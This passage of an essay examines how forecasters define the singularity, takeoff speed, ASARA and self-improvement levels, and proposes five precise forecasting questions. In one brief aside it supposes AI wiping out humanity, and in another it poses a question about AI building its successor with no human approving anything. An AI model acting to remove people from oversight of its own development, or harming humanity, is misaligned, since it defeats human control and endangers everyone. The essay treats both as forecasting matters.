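| Growth in 2041 | 12% | 3% | 4% |
| Growth in 2042 | 18% | 10% | 5% |
| Growth in 2043 | 22% | 35% | 6% |
| Growth in 2044 | 25% | 120% | 6% |
| Nordhaus's Singularity | 2043 | 2043 | Never |
| Davidson's explosive growth | Never | 2043 | Never |
| Christiano's takeoff | Slow | Fast | Fast, if read literally |

Nordhaus's test gives the first two futures the same date, although they would feel very different to live through. In the third, AI surpasses every expert in 2041, but laws and slow adoption keep it out of most of the economy. Christiano's definition counts any future without a slow takeoff as a fast one, so a world whose output never doubles within four years technically counts as fast, even if AI research stops. He surely didn't intend this, and requiring output to double within a year at some point would fix it.

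Even steady progress in AI can produce a fast takeoff by this test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum post, argues that AI might have little effect on the economy until it is about to transform it. According to a reply, apparently by Christiano, whether the takeoff is fast depends on how quickly AI's output grows. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI can replace people perfectly. If AI's output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI's output goes from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years the total rose from about 101 to 200, and a little human growth would make that a full doubling, so the takeoff is slow. If AI's output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI's output goes from 50 to 200, taking the total from 150 to 300. The total rose only from 100 to 150 in the four years before,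 so the takeoff is fast. The same reply raises the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, mostly in futures close to the boundary, and adds that the result may depend on how people value AI research when they measure output.

"Slow takeoff" also has other meanings. AI Impacts quotes Nick Bostrom's definition, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one lasts months or years. What Yudkowsky called a slow takeoff in 2001 would therefore be moderate by Bostrom's definition. A set of slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, distinguishes how quickly AI's abilities grow from how quickly its impact on the world grows. The third future in the table has a fast takeoff in abilities but hardly any takeoff in impact.

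Despite these problems, a threshold lets researchers check a claim against data. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out what the economy should look like as a singularity approaches. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary of his six tests, productivity growth should speed up, but it was slowing. The share of income going to owners of capital should approach 100%, but at its recent pace that would take about a century. He concluded that the singularity was not near. His data predate today's AI models, and if AI abilities can advance long before they have a matching economic impact, such tests would give little warning.

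### Terms that nobody reuses, and terms that change

Exact terms make forecasts comparable only if several people use them. Cunningham charted which publications coined each term in this debate and which later ones adopted it. Most terms never appeared again, which suggests that people who invent a better term are usually the only ones who use it. The few terms that caught on include "singularity", "intelligence explosion", "recursive self-improvement" and "explosive growth", along with a recent group of terms that includes ASARA and "superhuman AI researcher". The chart is only a rough guide, because Cunningham chose the publications himself and the newest terms have had little time to spread.

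The terms that do spread change their meaning. ASARA has had at least three definitions since 2025:

- AI that can substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company (Eth and Davidson).
- AI that can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast (Davidson and Houlden).
- AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models (Field and colleagues).

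The second definition requires 900 times as much thinking as the researchers it replaces could do. Claude arguably meets the third already, since it writes most of Anthropic's code. Field and colleagues broadened the definition to avoid leading the people they interviewed, which is sensible, but a forecast for ASARA now means little unless the forecaster says which definition they are using.

The definition of "superhuman AI researcher" changed within eight months. In April 2025, *AI 2027* defined it as AI that could do the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. By December, the AI had to be 30 times faster, with 30 times more agents, and had to match other top researchers in their own specialties. An AI that worked five times as fast as the best researcher could therefore meet the April definition but not the December one. The meaning of "explosive growth"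 has also changed. In a 2026 paper, Davidson and his co-authors use it for growth that keeps accelerating. Constant growth of 35% a year meets his 2021 definition but not this one. Growth that rises from 3% to 3.1% and then 3.2% could be explosive under the 2026 definition only.

Scales drift in the same way. In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions published "The Last AI Built by Humans", which divides self-improvement into five levels. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI at the first level carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. It then begins to choose how to upgrade itself, and at later levels it works out what new information or experience it needs and adapts after release. At the last level, it keeps refining its methods of improvement. Improvements have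 to last beyond a single task and pass to successor systems. The researchers gave no timetable.

The levels solve a problem by replacing "has RSI begun?" with a question about how far it has gone. But Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford told Live Science, in *Could AI ever build itself?*, that a gradual handover may leave no obvious "last" model built by people. A high level also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is improving. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, places its system on the first three levels, though the improvement happens outside the model.

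By October there were rival scales. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) has levels from L0 to L5, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) has levels from L0 to L3. "Level 3" is in the middle of the September scale but at the top of the *Physical AI* scale, where it requires a controlled experiment showing that the AI has become better at improving things.

Researchers rarely run such an experiment. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) describe a "swap test" that compares the improvement procedure a system used in, say, January with the one it had developed by June. Both procedures are given the same starting system and the same budget, to see which produces the better successor. Of the 114 studies they examined, 26 claimed a better improvement procedure, but only four compared the earlier and later versions this way.

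### What precision costs

AI can also meet an exact test without bringing about the change that people cared about. OpenAI's GDPval measures how well models do realistic tasks from many occupations. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 reached parity with professionals soon after the benchmark came out, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. Someone who predicted that score correctly and used it to forecast job losses could still have been wrong about the losses. Slow adoption may partly explain the muted economic effects, but Epoch AI also thinks the benchmark leaves out some of what the jobs involve.

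Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test that only an intelligent machine could pass, a machine passes it, and everyone decides that it didn't require intelligence after all. Sometimes the test was a poor substitute for what sceptics meant by intelligence, although rejecting it afterwards can look like cheating.

Forecasters may also keep the event fixed and revise the measurement they think signals it. The AI Futures Project reports that Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the task length AI must handle before it can replace a company's programmers. His median fell from three years of human work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The revision is legitimate, but a reader who took "three years" as the definition of the event would think he had weakened the definition.

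The growth tests might also stop working if AI wiped out humanity. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that GDP would then be a usable measure only if someone could put a dollar value on whatever the AIs made for themselves.

Narrow terms can also be hard for the public to understand. Karnofsky apologised for the name PASTA in a footnote, and a newspaper reader is unlikely to know what ASARA means. Open Philanthropy's experience suggests that even a term made of ordinary words can mislead most newcomers. A writer can use "singularity" to say what an article is about and still specify the exact event being forecast.

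### Five questions in place of one

"When will the singularity arrive?" could be about any of the things in this table. Each row turns one of them into a question with a deadline and a way to settle it.

| What the person may mean | Question | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | By the end of 2028, will a leading AI company have built a new top model with no person choosing, writing or approving anything along the way? | An outside evaluator inspects the company's records |
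| Acceleration | By the end of 2030, will the best AI score on a fixed index rise as much in one year as in the previous three combined? | The organisation that runs the index publishes the scores |
| Superhuman ability | By the end of 2035, will AI outperform leading specialists at 45 of 50 listed kinds of office work? | Experts judge the work without knowing who did it |
| Economic upheaval | By the end of 2040, will world output in some year be at least 30% above its highest earlier level? | World Bank figures available by the end of 2042 |
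| Failure of prediction | By the end of 2040, will a panel of good forecasters do no better than chance on 200 questions about the year ahead? | Their forecasts get scored a year later |

The economic question compares output with its highest earlier level, as Erdil and Besiroglu did in 2024, so that a recovery doesn't count. If a war cut output from 100 to 70, a return to 100 would be growth of 43%, but nobody would call it a singularity. A "yes" to the acceleration question wouldn't establish self-sustaining acceleration, because progress might still depend on more chips and staff. The last question is meant to test Vinge's idea that prediction will fail, which people usually treat as untestable.

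Suppose two people both say "the singularity will probably come by 2045". The first gives the five questions probabilities of 60%, 70%, 90%, 20% and 5%, and the second gives 10%, 15%, 60%, 50% and 5%. They agree only on the fifth question. The first expects AI to take over its own development soon without changing the economy much by 2040, while the second expects a slower start and a bigger economic effect.

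The numbers in the questions are partly arbitrary, as Cotra says of her 25%. Asking about 25 and 49 of the 50 kinds of work, as well as 45, would show how much the choice of number matters. Asking about several deadlines would produce a timeline from each forecaster's answers. The format of the question would still affect the answers, as it did in the AI Impacts surveys.

Two published forecasts come close to the first question. Clark gives a probability of more than 60% that an AI will build its successor without human help by the end of 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a little under 30% for full automation of AI research by the same date, up from about 15%. The shared deadline makes the two numbers much easier to compare than "soon" and "not so soon", but the forecasts may be about different events. By Cotra's test, research can count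 as fully automated while people still make a modest difference to its speed, which is easier to achieve than an AI building its successor without them. If the Redwood forecast uses a similar test, the lower number is for the easier event, and the real disagreement is wider than it looks.

### Do exact questions reduce disagreement?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether replacing a word such as "singularity" with exact questions brings forecasts closer together or makes them more accurate. The closest evidence suggests that people often still disagree when they share a definition. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI that could keep growing its own population if every human died. Cotra thought it was nearly imminent, while Lee thought it might never happen. Field and colleagues gave set definitions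 to the 25 researchers they interviewed, who also disagreed about timelines.

The definitions are still useful. Cotra and Lee could discuss humanoid robots and the know-how that people never write down because they weren't arguing about what "self-sufficient" meant. Splitting a question can also show where a disagreement lies, as METR's small pilot study did by telling both groups to assume that AI was already good at research. But that instruction changed the question's premise as well as how exact it was.

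Accuracy is harder to study because nobody can score a forecast of "the singularity" until people agree on what counts. To avoid this problem, researchers could ask pairs of forecasters to discuss their disagreement, half using the word and half using the five questions, and then have everyone forecast the same list of events for the following year. Researchers could compare the spread of the two groups' answers to see whether exact questions had reduced disagreement, and compare their scores to see whether accuracy had improved. However, a year's results would provide little evidence about forecasts for 2040, as the forecasts for 2025 showed.
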